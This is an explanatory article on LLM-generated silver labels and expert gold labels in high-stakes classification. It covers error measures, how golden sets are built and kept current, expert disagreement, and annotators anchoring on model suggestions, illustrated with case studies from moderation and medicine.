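# Silver datasets: LLM-generated labels alongside human gold labels in high-stakes classification

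## What gold and silver labels are

A gold label is a category that a qualified person has assigned to an item, or that several such people have agreed on after disagreeing, and that others treat as the correct answer. A silver label is a category that a large language model (LLM) has assigned to an item and that no person has individually confirmed. Organisations use both when they have far more material than their experts can read, such as posts that may contain hate speech, adverts that fall under drug or finance rules, or documents that may leak personal data. Experts label a few thousand items, an LLM labels tens of thousands or millions more, and a cheaper method handles the rest.

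A *golden set* is a collection of items with gold labels. Its main use is to test other sources of labels, so *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to keep it out of prompts and training data. A model that has been given the answers will score well even if it would label new items poorly. A *silver dataset* is a collection of items with silver labels, usually far larger than the golden set.

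The *labeller* is the specific combination of LLM, prompt and settings that produces the silver labels. The definition is narrow because small changes to any of these can affect the labels. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of hidden contradictions between biomedical abstracts, reports that it tested its silver labelling with a 72-billion-parameter model but used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family for the release. Even when the smaller model was re-run on 100 examples, its labels matched the released ones only 70% of the time, so users of the data learn little from the name of the model family alone.

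A *student classifier* is a small, cheap model trained on silver labels, often with some gold labels mixed in. For *MegaWika 2*, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) scraped 63 million web pages cited by Wikipedia articles. Many were useless (error messages, paywalls, adverts), so they wanted a quality score for each page. Two of the researchers rated 200 pages by hand, and GPT-4o rated 50,000 using the same five-point rubric. The team then trained models of 100 to 300 million parameters on GPT-4o's ratings and used one of them to score the full collection. Each level of such a pipeline is a *tier*: experts, labeller, student classifier, or fixed rules such as a list of banned words. In a *cascade*, a cheaper tier labels the items it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a more expensive one.

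### A clean modern case

*AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) keeps gold and silver labels carefully separate. The researchers collected roughly 71,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, and had a small open model predict which ones were hateful. They used these predictions only to select 5,000 memes that would include many hateful ones. Three trained native speakers labelled those 5,000 by hand, for about $4,000 (80 cents a meme), and found 1,850 hateful. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the remaining 66,000 or so and marked 580 as hateful. The researchers call this second set silver because nobody verified its labels. They report all their main results on the 5,000 and offer the 66,000 for training, retrieval and later annotation.

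Readers can't tell from the paper how good the silver labels are. Gemini 3.1 Pro never classified the 5,000 gold memes. It only added details such as dialect and topic to them, and its prompt already included the human label. Kmainasi and colleagues also didn't include it among the models they tested. The nearest evidence isn't reassuring. Without extra training, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 46% of the hateful memes in the gold test split, and GPT-5 found 28%.

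The instructions for the gold and silver labels also differ. The human guidelines define hate as an attack on a protected characteristic, and they list ethnicity, religion, sex, disability and others. The prompt for the silver labels adds "political/social group" to the list and leaves out the human rule that attacks on terrorist organisations do not count. The two sets of labels in this dataset therefore use slightly different definitions of hate, and can disagree even when the model follows its prompt correctly.

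Hateful memes make up 37% of the gold set and 0.87% of the silver set. Most of that gap probably comes from the selection, which deliberately moved likely hateful memes into the gold set. Pooling the two sets gives about 3.4%, assuming Gemini's count of 580 hateful memes in the silver set is correct.

### What makes a classification high-stakes

A classification is high-stakes when errors can do serious harm. The harm usually depends on the type of error. Missing a page of dangerous medical advice can injure a reader, while a false alarm can take down a page that somebody needed. Kmainasi and colleagues treat missed hateful memes as the most important safety failure in moderation, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

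The cases that matter also tend to be rare. The memes came partly from groups and pages where hateful material was likely to circulate, yet the great majority were harmless. The example below uses an invented platform to show an arithmetical consequence of this rarity.

People also disagree about where a category's boundary lies, such as whether a joke about a sect is hateful. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study by Bui and colleagues (2025) in which annotators from five countries agreed on the labels of memes only 74% of the time, and American and Indian annotators only 67%. A trained team can reach much higher agreement than this with written rules, but the rules do so by stipulating where the boundary lies, so a gold label on such an item is partly a policy decision. Models also make errors at this boundary. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically read the dialect and recognised the picture correctly,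 but then mistook sectarian or misogynist attacks for humour.

### The measures, on an invented platform

Suppose a platform hosts 10 million pages, and 1% of them give dangerous medical advice. The 100,000 most popular pages receive 80% of all views. An expert label costs $5, an LLM label 1 cent, and a label from a student classifier a thousandth of a cent. The labeller finds 90% of the dangerous pages and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as dangerous.

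In this invented example, labelling every page would cost $50 million with experts, $100,000 with the LLM labeller and $100 with the student. The LLM price is, if anything, too high for short texts. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 for 267,246 LLM judgements in *SynthAVE*, an Amazon dataset of product listings, or about a tenth of a cent each.

The popular pages are the *high-traffic items* and the other 9.9 million are the *long tail*. The average high-traffic page gets about 400 times as many views as the average long-tail page. Experts would charge $500,000 to label the high-traffic pages, which make up 1% of the platform's pages and 80% of its views.

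*Prevalence* is the true share of items that belong to the category sought, here 1%. It can also mean the category's share of views, which may be quite different. If all the dangerous pages were in the long tail, and views there were spread evenly, dangerous advice would make up 1% of pages but only about 0.2% of views.

*Sensitivity*, also known as recall, is the share of true cases that a labeller finds, which is 0.90 for this labeller. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it wrongly marks as cases, which is 0.02. Applying these rates to all 10 million pages gives the following counts.

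| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller marks the page | 90,000 | 198,000 | 288,000 |
| Labeller does not mark it | 10,000 | 9,702,000 | 9,712,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

The labeller marks 288,000 pages, or 2.88% of the total, although only 1% are dangerous. *Precision* is the share of marked items that really are cases, and here it is 90,000 out of 288,000, about 31%. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

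precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) ≈ 0.31.

A labeller that is working properly can still mark more harmless pages than dangerous ones, as it does here, because 2% of 9.9 million harmless pages is more than 90% of 100,000 dangerous ones. If the platform removed every marked page, it would remove more than two harmless pages for each dangerous one. If it sent them all to experts instead, it would pay $1.44 million, or $16 per dangerous page found, and still miss 10,000 dangerous pages. Using the share of marked pages to estimate prevalence would overstate it by a factor of almost three, though the estimate can be corrected if the error rates are known.

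Plain accuracy is nearly useless here because a rule that marks nothing is right on 99% of pages, compared with 97.9% for the labeller.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) deals with part of this problem. It takes the observed agreement between two sources of labels, p_o, and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, p_e, which is what the two would reach if each kept its own rate of marking but scattered its marks at random:

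κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between the labeller and the truth, observed agreement (p_o) is 0.979, but chance agreement (p_e) is 0.962 because nearly all pages are harmless and the labeller leaves nearly all pages unmarked. Kappa is therefore 0.46. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), one author hand-labelled 250 case notes by the client's primary need and agreed with the silver labels on 69%. The notes fall into many categories, so chance agreement was 0.12 and kappa was 0.65, higher than in the first example even though raw agreement was lower.

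Kappa, like precision, depends on prevalence, so both can mislead when a golden set has a much higher proportion of true cases than the world does. If the same labeller, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, is tested on a set with 37% true cases, the proportion in the AHA-MEMES gold set, its precision rises from 31% to 96% and its kappa from 0.46 to 0.89. A platform that expected those golden-set figures to hold across its 10 million pages would greatly overestimate both. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate change less between the two settings, provided the cases in the golden set are about as hard as those outside it.

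The last measure is *calibration*, which applies to labellers that can attach a confidence score to each label, as many can. It is how well those scores match the observed rate of being right. If a well-calibrated labeller gives a confidence of 0.9 to 10,000 of its marks, about 9,000 of those pages should be dangerous. A labeller that gave 0.9 to all 288,000 marks would be badly overconfident, even if its sensitivity were high.

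### Synthetic data, crowd labels and confirmed labels

Silver labels, which a model assigns to real items, are often confused with synthetic data, where the model writes the items themselves. Scarinci and colleagues, for example, generated altered versions of the text for real Amazon products so that it would support, contradict or omit a given attribute, such as colour. Each label existed before its text, so an error meant that the text didn't match its intended label. They estimate that this happened in 9.5% of cases before any checking. The designer also chooses the mix of labels in such data, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

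A study can use both gold and silver labels. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* compares classifiers trained on real notes with classifiers trained on model-written ones, and scores them all against silver labels. It also uses 250 hand labels to check whether the silver labels distorted the comparison, and the classifiers' ranking did not change.

Crowd labels come from people, usually non-specialists who are paid by the item. Their quality varies from worker to worker, and *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reviews how requesters mix in items with known gold labels, then retrain, down-weight or drop the workers who get them wrong. Requesters can test an LLM labeller the same way. But crowd workers' mistakes partly cancel out when several workers label the same item, while a single labeller that misreads one kind of joke is likely to misread it across the whole dataset.

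Gold labels differ from silver ones in that a qualified person has checked them. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which is about turning research papers into standard descriptions of the datasets they present, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the entries in both of its collections. People validated the entries in one collection, which became the gold benchmark. The other collection, which covers 500 papers whose datasets rank highest by downloads, is silver because nobody reviewed it. A label proposed by a model therefore counts as gold once a qualified person confirms it, though how reliable a quick confirmation is depends on how carefully that person looked.

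Some projects have people check a sample of the labels, rather than all or none of them. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to judge mathematical proofs, uses the phrase "human-audited silver labels". People check part of a batch, and if the batch passes, the labels on which the LLM's judgements were unanimous go into the training data. Scarinci and colleagues ran 21 combinations of model and prompt over every item, sent the 1,416 items where the majority contradicted the intended label to an expert, and audited 400 of the others. No person looked at the remaining 10,910. Such checks can justify a good deal of trust in the batch, but the unchecked items in it are still silver.

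### Where the term comes from

The word "silver" first described people. *Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) compared three classes of judge for testing search engines and found low agreement among them. Gold judges were experts who had written the search topics, silver judges were experts who had not, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic authors.

The automatic sense of "silver" comes from CALBC, a European project in biomedical text mining. Its first article, *CALBC silver standard corpus* (2010), describes pooling the output of several programs that find names of biological entities in text. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhman, van Mulligen and colleagues (2010) describe using four programs to mark genes, diseases and species in 150,000 abstracts on immunology. The corpus kept a phrase if at least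 two of the four programs agreed on it, with a matching step to decide whether they had marked essentially the same phrase. According to *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard* by Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues (2010), the project chose "silver" because the programs were known to vary in quality and coverage and to follow different guidelines.

Hahn and colleagues also tested how requiring taggers to agree affects label quality. They had one biologist annotate 3,236 abstracts and compared the output of five taggers with the biologist's annotations. Accepting any phrase that at least one tagger had marked gave an F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the best single tagger. Requiring four of the five to agree raised precision to 0.99 but lowered recall to 0.17.

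The project also invited other groups to reproduce its silver corpus with their own programs. Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard*, found that the two best systems had both trained on that corpus. They matched it with average F-scores of 86% and 85%, compared with 76% for the best of the programs used to build it. These scores measure agreement with the silver corpus, so they don't show whether the two systems were any better at identifying biomedical terms correctly.

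Results are mixed on whether silver labels can replace gold for training. In *Training text chunkers on a silver standard corpus*, Kang, van Mulligen and Kors (2012) used silver labels to train programs that split sentences into phrases, and lost less than one percentage point on noun phrases compared with gold. They also cite Chowdhury and Lavelli, who trained a gene-name recogniser on the silver-labelled CALBC corpus and did considerably worse than with gold. Kang and colleagues suspected that the two subject areas differed too much, or that the silver labels were too poor for the harder task.

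Machine learning had meanwhile developed similar ideas under other names. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) trained a neural network on its own predictions for unlabelled data, treating the class it rated most probable as the true label. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known tool for weak supervision, which uses cheap, noisy sources in place of hand labels. Users write small rules, or "labelling functions". One rule might label a sentence true if the word "causes" comes after a chemical and before a disease, label it false if the order is reversed, and otherwise abstain. Snorkel estimates each rule's reliability from the pattern of agreements and conflicts between rules, without any gold labels, and combines their votes into a probability for each item. A classifier then trains on those probabilities and learns to handle items that no rule covers. Today's student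 classifiers are trained in the same way, with an LLM in place of the rules.

At least two separately built programs supported each CALBC label, while an LLM label in the style of AHA-MEMES rests on one model's output for one prompt, unless researchers add more models or prompts.

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a silver label. Scarinci and colleagues reserve the term for labels from a consensus of annotators or a highly reliable automatic procedure, and put the output of heuristics and weak models in a lower class, bronze. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to produce its reference labels and calls them a "bronze standard", though Kmainasi and colleagues would call them silver. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), the silver labels are older entries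 in chemistry databases, which the LLMs are used to check. The models' majority label differed from one database's label on 43 assays, and a second database agreed with the models on 17 of those.

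## How a golden set is built and how far it can be trusted

A golden set begins with a written policy, because experts interpret a heading such as "dangerous medical advice" differently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Forum AI, a company that grades AI answers on subjects such as the news. Interviewers show several senior experts the same answers and ask them to explain their judgements. A small internal team turns the transcripts into draft standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons, and revises them until outside experts apply them consistently. A largely separate pool of experts then labels the data, which tests whether people who didn't help write the standards can apply them.

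Policies for large moderation teams leave even less to judgement. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call them "black and white codes" in *CoPE*. These policies give frontline reviewers almost no discretion and often tell them when to pass an item to someone senior.

A pilot shows where the label definitions are unclear. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two annotators first labelled the same 100 posts separately, using the platform's own definitions. They then reviewed every disagreement and wrote rules for difficult kinds of case, such as artistic nudity and violent figures of speech. Using these rules, they labelled all 4,000 posts with a kappa of 0.81. This agreement is informative because they worked independently and did not confer on labels. In the random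 sample of 1,000 posts, they disagreed on 31, settled 21 by discussion and left 10 to a third person, who also decided every dispute in the other samples.

At Forum AI, a senior expert adjudicates disputed items, and the team rewrites any standard that repeatedly causes disagreement. Some disputes remain even when everyone understands the standard. Goldfarb and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism" and send such items to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. When two experts applied the finished standards to new items, their agreement was 0.83 and 0.69 for source quality and 0.72 for neutrality on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

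The last step is versioning. The team stores each label with the policy text used to assign it, and publishes changes as a new version instead of editing the old one. Otherwise, when a labeller's score fell, nobody could tell whether the labeller had got worse, the items had got harder or the policy had changed.

### Pinterest's golden set

The fullest public account of a working golden set is *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), which ranks sources of labels by how far the image-sharing platform trusts them. Policy experts, who write the policy and have the final say on its meaning, rank highest. Subject-matter experts come next, then experienced lead reviewers, then the sources that can label in bulk: large review teams, LLMs and conventional classifiers. The subject-matter experts label and adjudicate the golden set, and Pinterest tests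 the bulk sources against it.

Pinterest measures agreement between labellers (with kappa) separately from correctness (against the golden set), which helps to locate faults. Low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training is poor. High agreement with low correctness, which a team looking only at kappa would mistake for success, means that the reviewers share a misreading and need retraining on that one point.

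Two further measures describe the items in the set, whatever their labels. Both start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from each image so that similar images get similar numbers. A second model compresses the embeddings into codes, and the first code places each image in one of 256 broad clusters. *Semantic coverage* is the share of clusters in which the golden set has at least one item:

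coverage = (clusters with at least one golden item) / 256.

A set with items in 192 clusters has a coverage of 75%. The measure detects kinds of image that no expert has labelled, so nobody knows how well a labeller performs on them. It is coarse because a single item is enough to cover a cluster. The clusters are also based on how images look, so two photographs of the same pills could share a cluster even if one caption gave a safe dose and the other a lethal one.

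The second measure, *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD), compares the mix of clusters in the golden set, P_D, with the mix in live traffic, P_prod:

JSD = ½ KL(P_D ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_prod ‖ M), where M = ½ (P_D + P_prod)

and KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) log₂ [P(c) / Q(c)], summed over the clusters c.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Comparing each mix with their average, M, keeps the result between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). Suppose there were only two clusters, and one of them, swimwear photographs, made up 1% of traffic but half of the golden set. Coverage would be 100%, but JSD would be about 0.28, revealing a skew that coverage misses. Pinterest deliberately over-represents rare content and edge cases, so it doesn't try to bring JSD to zero. The team uses it to measure how far the set has moved from live traffic.

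To choose new items, Pinterest trains a classifier to estimate, from an item's embedding, the probability that the item is already in the golden set:

p(item ∈ golden set | embedding).

A low probability means the set holds few items like the candidate, so low-scoring candidates go to the experts first. Candidates come from sources such as user reports and the samples Pinterest uses to measure prevalence. Once the experts have labelled a batch, the system publishes a new version of the set and recalculates coverage and divergence, and the new version guides the next selection. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but an unfamiliar item isn't necessarily difficult. A photograph of an unusual tractor, for example, may raise coverage without testing anyone's understanding of the adult-content policy. Tian and colleagues publish no coverage or divergence figures, so outsiders can't judge how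 well the selection works.

When a policy changes at Pinterest, subject-matter experts relabel the existing golden set under the new policy and keep the old labels beside the new ones. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how many items moved from allowed to forbidden, or vice versa, before anyone rewrites a prompt or retrains a reviewer. Pinterest then scores every reviewer and LLM against only the new labels.

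Relabelling everything takes a lot of expert time. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that bases its decisions on a library of past cases. Its moderators use similarity and keyword searches to find the cases that a policy change might affect, then revise only those and log the changes. Any case that both searches miss keeps its outdated label. Such cases may be hard to foresee. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images under changing rules, a small edit to one clause can reverse the right answer.

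### Hard cases and live traffic

Pinterest's golden set for adult content has a balance of violations and harmless items, unlike live traffic. The Bluesky benchmark shows how much such a choice can matter. Majumdar and colleagues ran the same models on four samples of 1,000 posts. One was random, one held posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled as harmful, one held unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and one held posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.5 with the full policy in its prompt. The false-positive rates are calculated from the other figures.

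| Sample | Unsafe posts | Annotator disagreements | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31 | 0.55 | 0.67 | about 1.5% |
| Labelled harmful by Bluesky | 83.7% | 163 | 0.88 | 0.97 | about 68% |
| Similar but unlabelled | 34.6% | 120 | 0.80 | 0.87 | about 11% |
| Verified organisations | 0% | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0% |

Precision rises with prevalence, as it did on the invented platform, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 is expected. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on prevalence, yet it ranges from 1.5% to 68%. Bluesky's service had already marked the harmless posts in the second sample as harmful, so they are unusually easy to mistake for violations. A team that tested only on that sample would expect the model to flag two-thirds of all harmless posts. It would also overestimate recall, probably because violations that one system has already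 caught are easier for another to find.

The random sample contains too few unsafe posts to measure recall precisely. The model found about 18 of the 27, so the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. The sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled contains 837 unsafe posts. A golden set rich in violations and borderline items gives experts many more chances to see where a labeller misreads the policy. It also reveals differences between prompts that would look identical on ordinary posts, though it can't be used to measure the error rate on live traffic.

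For that, Pinterest uses a separate sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, want the false-positive rate as viewers experience it, in which each harmless item j counts in proportion to its views:

f̄ = Σ C_j f_j / Σ C_j,

where C_j is the item's number of views and f_j the chance that the labeller wrongly marks it. If popular items are also harder to label, a conveniently assembled test set will give the wrong f̄, however good its labels. Pinterest therefore sends human reviewers a random part of the items that it samples each day. It knows each item's chance of selection and can weight the results to match all views.

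### Google's method for spending few expert labels

Google's advertising team has used expert labels for training as well as testing, and tried to replace 100,000 cheaper labels with a few hundred expert ones. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, start with an LLM that has seen few or no examples of the task and use it to label a large pool of adverts as, say, clickbait or harmless. Software then groups similar adverts within each class and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one. From these overlaps it picks pairs of very similar adverts with different labels, and experts judge both adverts in each pair. If the budget doesn't cover every pair, the experts start with those that represent more of the pool.

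The team splits the experts' labels at random, fine-tunes the model on one part and tests it on the other. The improved model then labels the pool again. The cycle stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when its agreement with them stops rising.

Krause and Chang tried this with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), on a simpler and a harder task. The expert-labelled training sets had about 400 examples for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one. For comparison, Krause and Chang also fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. All figures below are Cohen's kappa.

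| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Nano-1 after crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1 after expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2 after crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2 after expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred examples as with 100,000. Only the larger model improved, and it still performed well below the experts. Krause and Chang report that, in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' own kappa exceeds 0.8, though kappa was just below that on the harder task and there was still a gain. These experiments cut the number of training examples 250-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which they give no scores.

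It's hard to say what caused the gain, because several things changed at once. Experts replaced crowd workers, borderline pairs replaced ordinary adverts, and the share of violations rose from about 5% to about 40%. The test items also came from the same borderline pairs as the new training items, which may have favoured models trained on those items. The selection method would have been tested more fairly if experts had also labelled a few hundred random adverts.

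The method also depends on the first model giving similar adverts opposite labels. If the model consistently labels a whole family of clickbait harmless, no neighbouring advert has the opposite label, and experts never see a pair from that family. Pinterest's selection could still find the family if it looks unlike the examples already in the golden set, so the two methods complement each other.

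### When experts disagree

Krause and Chang report kappa instead of precision and recall because they don't assume that a true answer exists. They say that even policy experts have to interpret and deliberate when judging fraud and unsafe adverts. If they are right, the term "gold" may wrongly suggest that each label is the true answer.

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) shows how much can depend on the way a team settles disagreements. It examines a benchmark for finding personal data in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators labelled nearly every text, and their labels matched exactly on 59%. Most of the disagreement was about where an item began or ended, such as whether a title belongs to a name. When both marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 97% of the time.

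A third pass was supposed to resolve disagreements, but it skipped some of them. In those cases, the pipeline almost always kept the first annotator's version. This happened on 10.6% of the texts, and the published labels don't record it. When an expert relabelled a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch, the expert's labels differed from the official gold labels on 22% of them.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored both annotators as if they were systems. Against the official gold labels, the first annotator had an F-score of 91.6 and the second 88.8. Against the expert's labels, they scored 86.7 and 86.8. The first annotator's lead of nearly three points came from a default setting that had copied that annotator's answers into the gold labels. The size of the effect is specific to this pipeline and may differ for model outputs, but few datasets keep the individual labels needed to check.

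Careful adjudication can hide disagreement too. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, includes 217 cases on which physicians disagreed. Under its instructions, an adjudicator identifies the source of the uncertainty and then chooses one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. The adjudicator's written explanation records the uncertainty, but a score based only on the chosen level leaves it out.

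Testing against a single label stops making sense when experts disagree too much. Suppose that 55% of qualified physicians would call each case in a set urgent. The majority label is then "urgent" for every case, and a physician drawn from the same group matches it only 55% of the time, barely better than random guessing. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when reference labels vary enough, a test can't distinguish an expert from someone who labels at random.

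One way to handle ambiguous items is to leave them out. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark, removes cases whose label depends on an ambiguity that the policy doesn't resolve. The remaining labels are easier to defend, but a platform that has to decide about every post can't leave out the ambiguous ones, and scores on the benchmark give little evidence of how well a model would handle them.

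Annotators' disagreements can also be numerous relative to the unsafe posts they find. In the random Bluesky sample, the annotators initially disagreed on 31 posts and finally judged 27 unsafe. Some of those disagreements may have been about the type of harm rather than its presence, but a different adjudicator could still noticeably change the estimate that 2.7% of posts were unsafe.

### Labels that people take from models

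Gold labels are also less independent than they look if the annotators saw a model's answers first. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared showing and hiding an LLM's labels while annotators labelled the emotional tone of Polish texts. Two annotators first corrected the LLM's labels for 40 texts, and their agreement with it and with each other ranged from 70% to 80%. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers then went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

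Two people and 40 texts are too few to establish that seeing the labels does no harm. The blind round also came second, after both annotators had learned how the model tended to answer. A much larger experiment suggests that seeing the labels does do harm. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about the pandemic and vaccination, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4.

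The workers' majority vote confirmed 40% of the themes GPT-4 had chosen when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them, even if the screen labeled them as AI-generated. The same model had an average F-score of 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided labels as the answer key, and 0.79 when they used labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what workers found in the conversations. Unaided workers found one reason for vaccine decisions, "basing decisions on data", in 4 excerpts, while workers with suggestions found it in 19. The workers with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, though they also had an extra question to answer.

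Part of the rise might reflect good suggestions that reminded workers of themes they had missed. The score of 0.79 is still unreliable, because the model's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. The workers weren't specialists and the task was subjective, so trained experts with a strict policy may be less easily influenced. A blind comparison is needed to confirm this, particularly because judging the labels by their consistency would favor the contaminated set. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes without help, and on 38% when the screen highlighted its choices in advance.

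Several recent golden sets carry a version of this risk:

- In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), one person adjudicated all 1,200 security incidents. That reviewer's blind labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels overrode it on only 553 incidents, or 46%. If both figures cover the whole set, the reviewer moved to the models' answer on about 350 incidents or more. Those changes may have been corrections or deference, and only a second reviewer could help to tell which.
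- For *Augur* (2026), a test of predictions about business and policy decisions, one author fixed 50 gold labels with help from Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models under test. The paper itself warns that this may have affected Opus's score.
- The quality check in *PolicyShiftGuard* shows people the gold answer and asks whether it is reasonable. They approved answers more often than other checks found people reaching them unaided. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the task is hard for humans, but anchoring on the displayed answer would produce the same gap.

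A team can avoid all this by hiding the model's answers, but it can't easily stop annotators from consulting a model themselves. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted to using it. Mercor, which supplies such workers, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

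Catching them is difficult. An internal document told those who check other contractors' work not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. These reviewers instead look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously quick work. When a label is just a ticked box, they can check only the timing. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose.

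These contractors mostly rated chatbot answers, and the accounts give no rate of AI use, so they don't show how many gold labels in moderation or medicine came from a model. They do show that annotators can use AI for work contracted as human labelling. If two annotators consult the same chatbot, their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because both may be repeating the chatbot's answer.

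### Gold as a chosen authority

Tian and colleagues call a label trustworthy if it reflects the intent of the written policy, and the people who wrote the policy have the final say on that intent. A gold label is then like a referee's decision, which is final because the rules give the referee that power. Disagreement among reviewers shows that the rules need clearer wording or the reviewers need better training, and a policy change can reverse a label without making the old one a mistake. Platforms need a standard like this because they have to decide what happens to each post, and if reviewers followed their own views, users would get different treatment for the same words.

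The reply works only for items on which the authority actually ruled. A default setting chose the gold label for a tenth of the personal-data texts, and no policy author endorsed that choice. *Case as Judge* adds whole batches of logged decisions to its case library once at least 95% of a sample agree, so many of its precedents may never have had an individual ruling. The authority also has to be consistent, because an expert who would decide the same item differently next month hasn't set a standard. A set with one adjudicator and one pass can't reveal such inconsistency, but experts could be given some old items again without their earlier answers to check for it.

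Having the authority to decide labels doesn't show that the policy's line is in the right place, either. When physicians disagreed about a patient's symptoms, the adjudicator's choice of level didn't determine whether the patient needed emergency care. If a policy on medical advice doesn't cover some kind of harm, a labeller could match every gold label and still pass pages that injure people in that way. More expert labels under the same policy wouldn't reveal the problem, but evidence from outside the labelling process might, such as injury reports, successful appeals or what later happened to the patients.

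Keeping every expert's original label alongside the adjudicated one takes little effort. It lets later users rescore a labeller against each expert, or under a different rule for settling disputes, and check whether its lead over another labeller holds. In the personal-data benchmark, a lead of almost three points did not hold under this kind of rescoring.

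## How an LLM produces silver labels and how they are tested

The simplest labeller is an off-the-shelf LLM with a carefully written prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the prompt format they use at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy text and the item with context such as the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The researchers break the policy into numbered steps that end in a verdict, and instruct the model to work through them before answering in a fixed format that software can read.

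Suppose the item is a page on the invented platform that recommends aspirin for a toddler's fever. The policy forbids advice that could seriously injure someone who follows it, but exempts pages that quote such advice in order to correct it. The steps ask whether the page gives medical advice, whether following it could cause injury (aspirin can trigger a rare and dangerous illness in children), and whether the page is correcting somebody else. The model returns a short reason, the label "dangerous" and a confidence of 0.93. Liu and colleagues write such an output as (r, ŷ, p̂), for the reason, the label and the probability that the item breaks the policy. The operator uses items with known labels to choose a threshold τ, and the system marks an item when

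p̂ ≥ τ.

A lower threshold catches more dangerous pages and wrongly marks more harmless ones.

An operator who skips this step and accepts the model's own yes or no is using a threshold that nobody chose. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. By its own standard for "toxic", it flagged 22.3% of them. It flagged 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and 18.8% of the others, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.25. These rates imply that people had labelled about 7.6% of the comments toxic, about a third as many as Haiku. The study also tested a stricter threshold, set so that Haiku flagged as many comments as people did.

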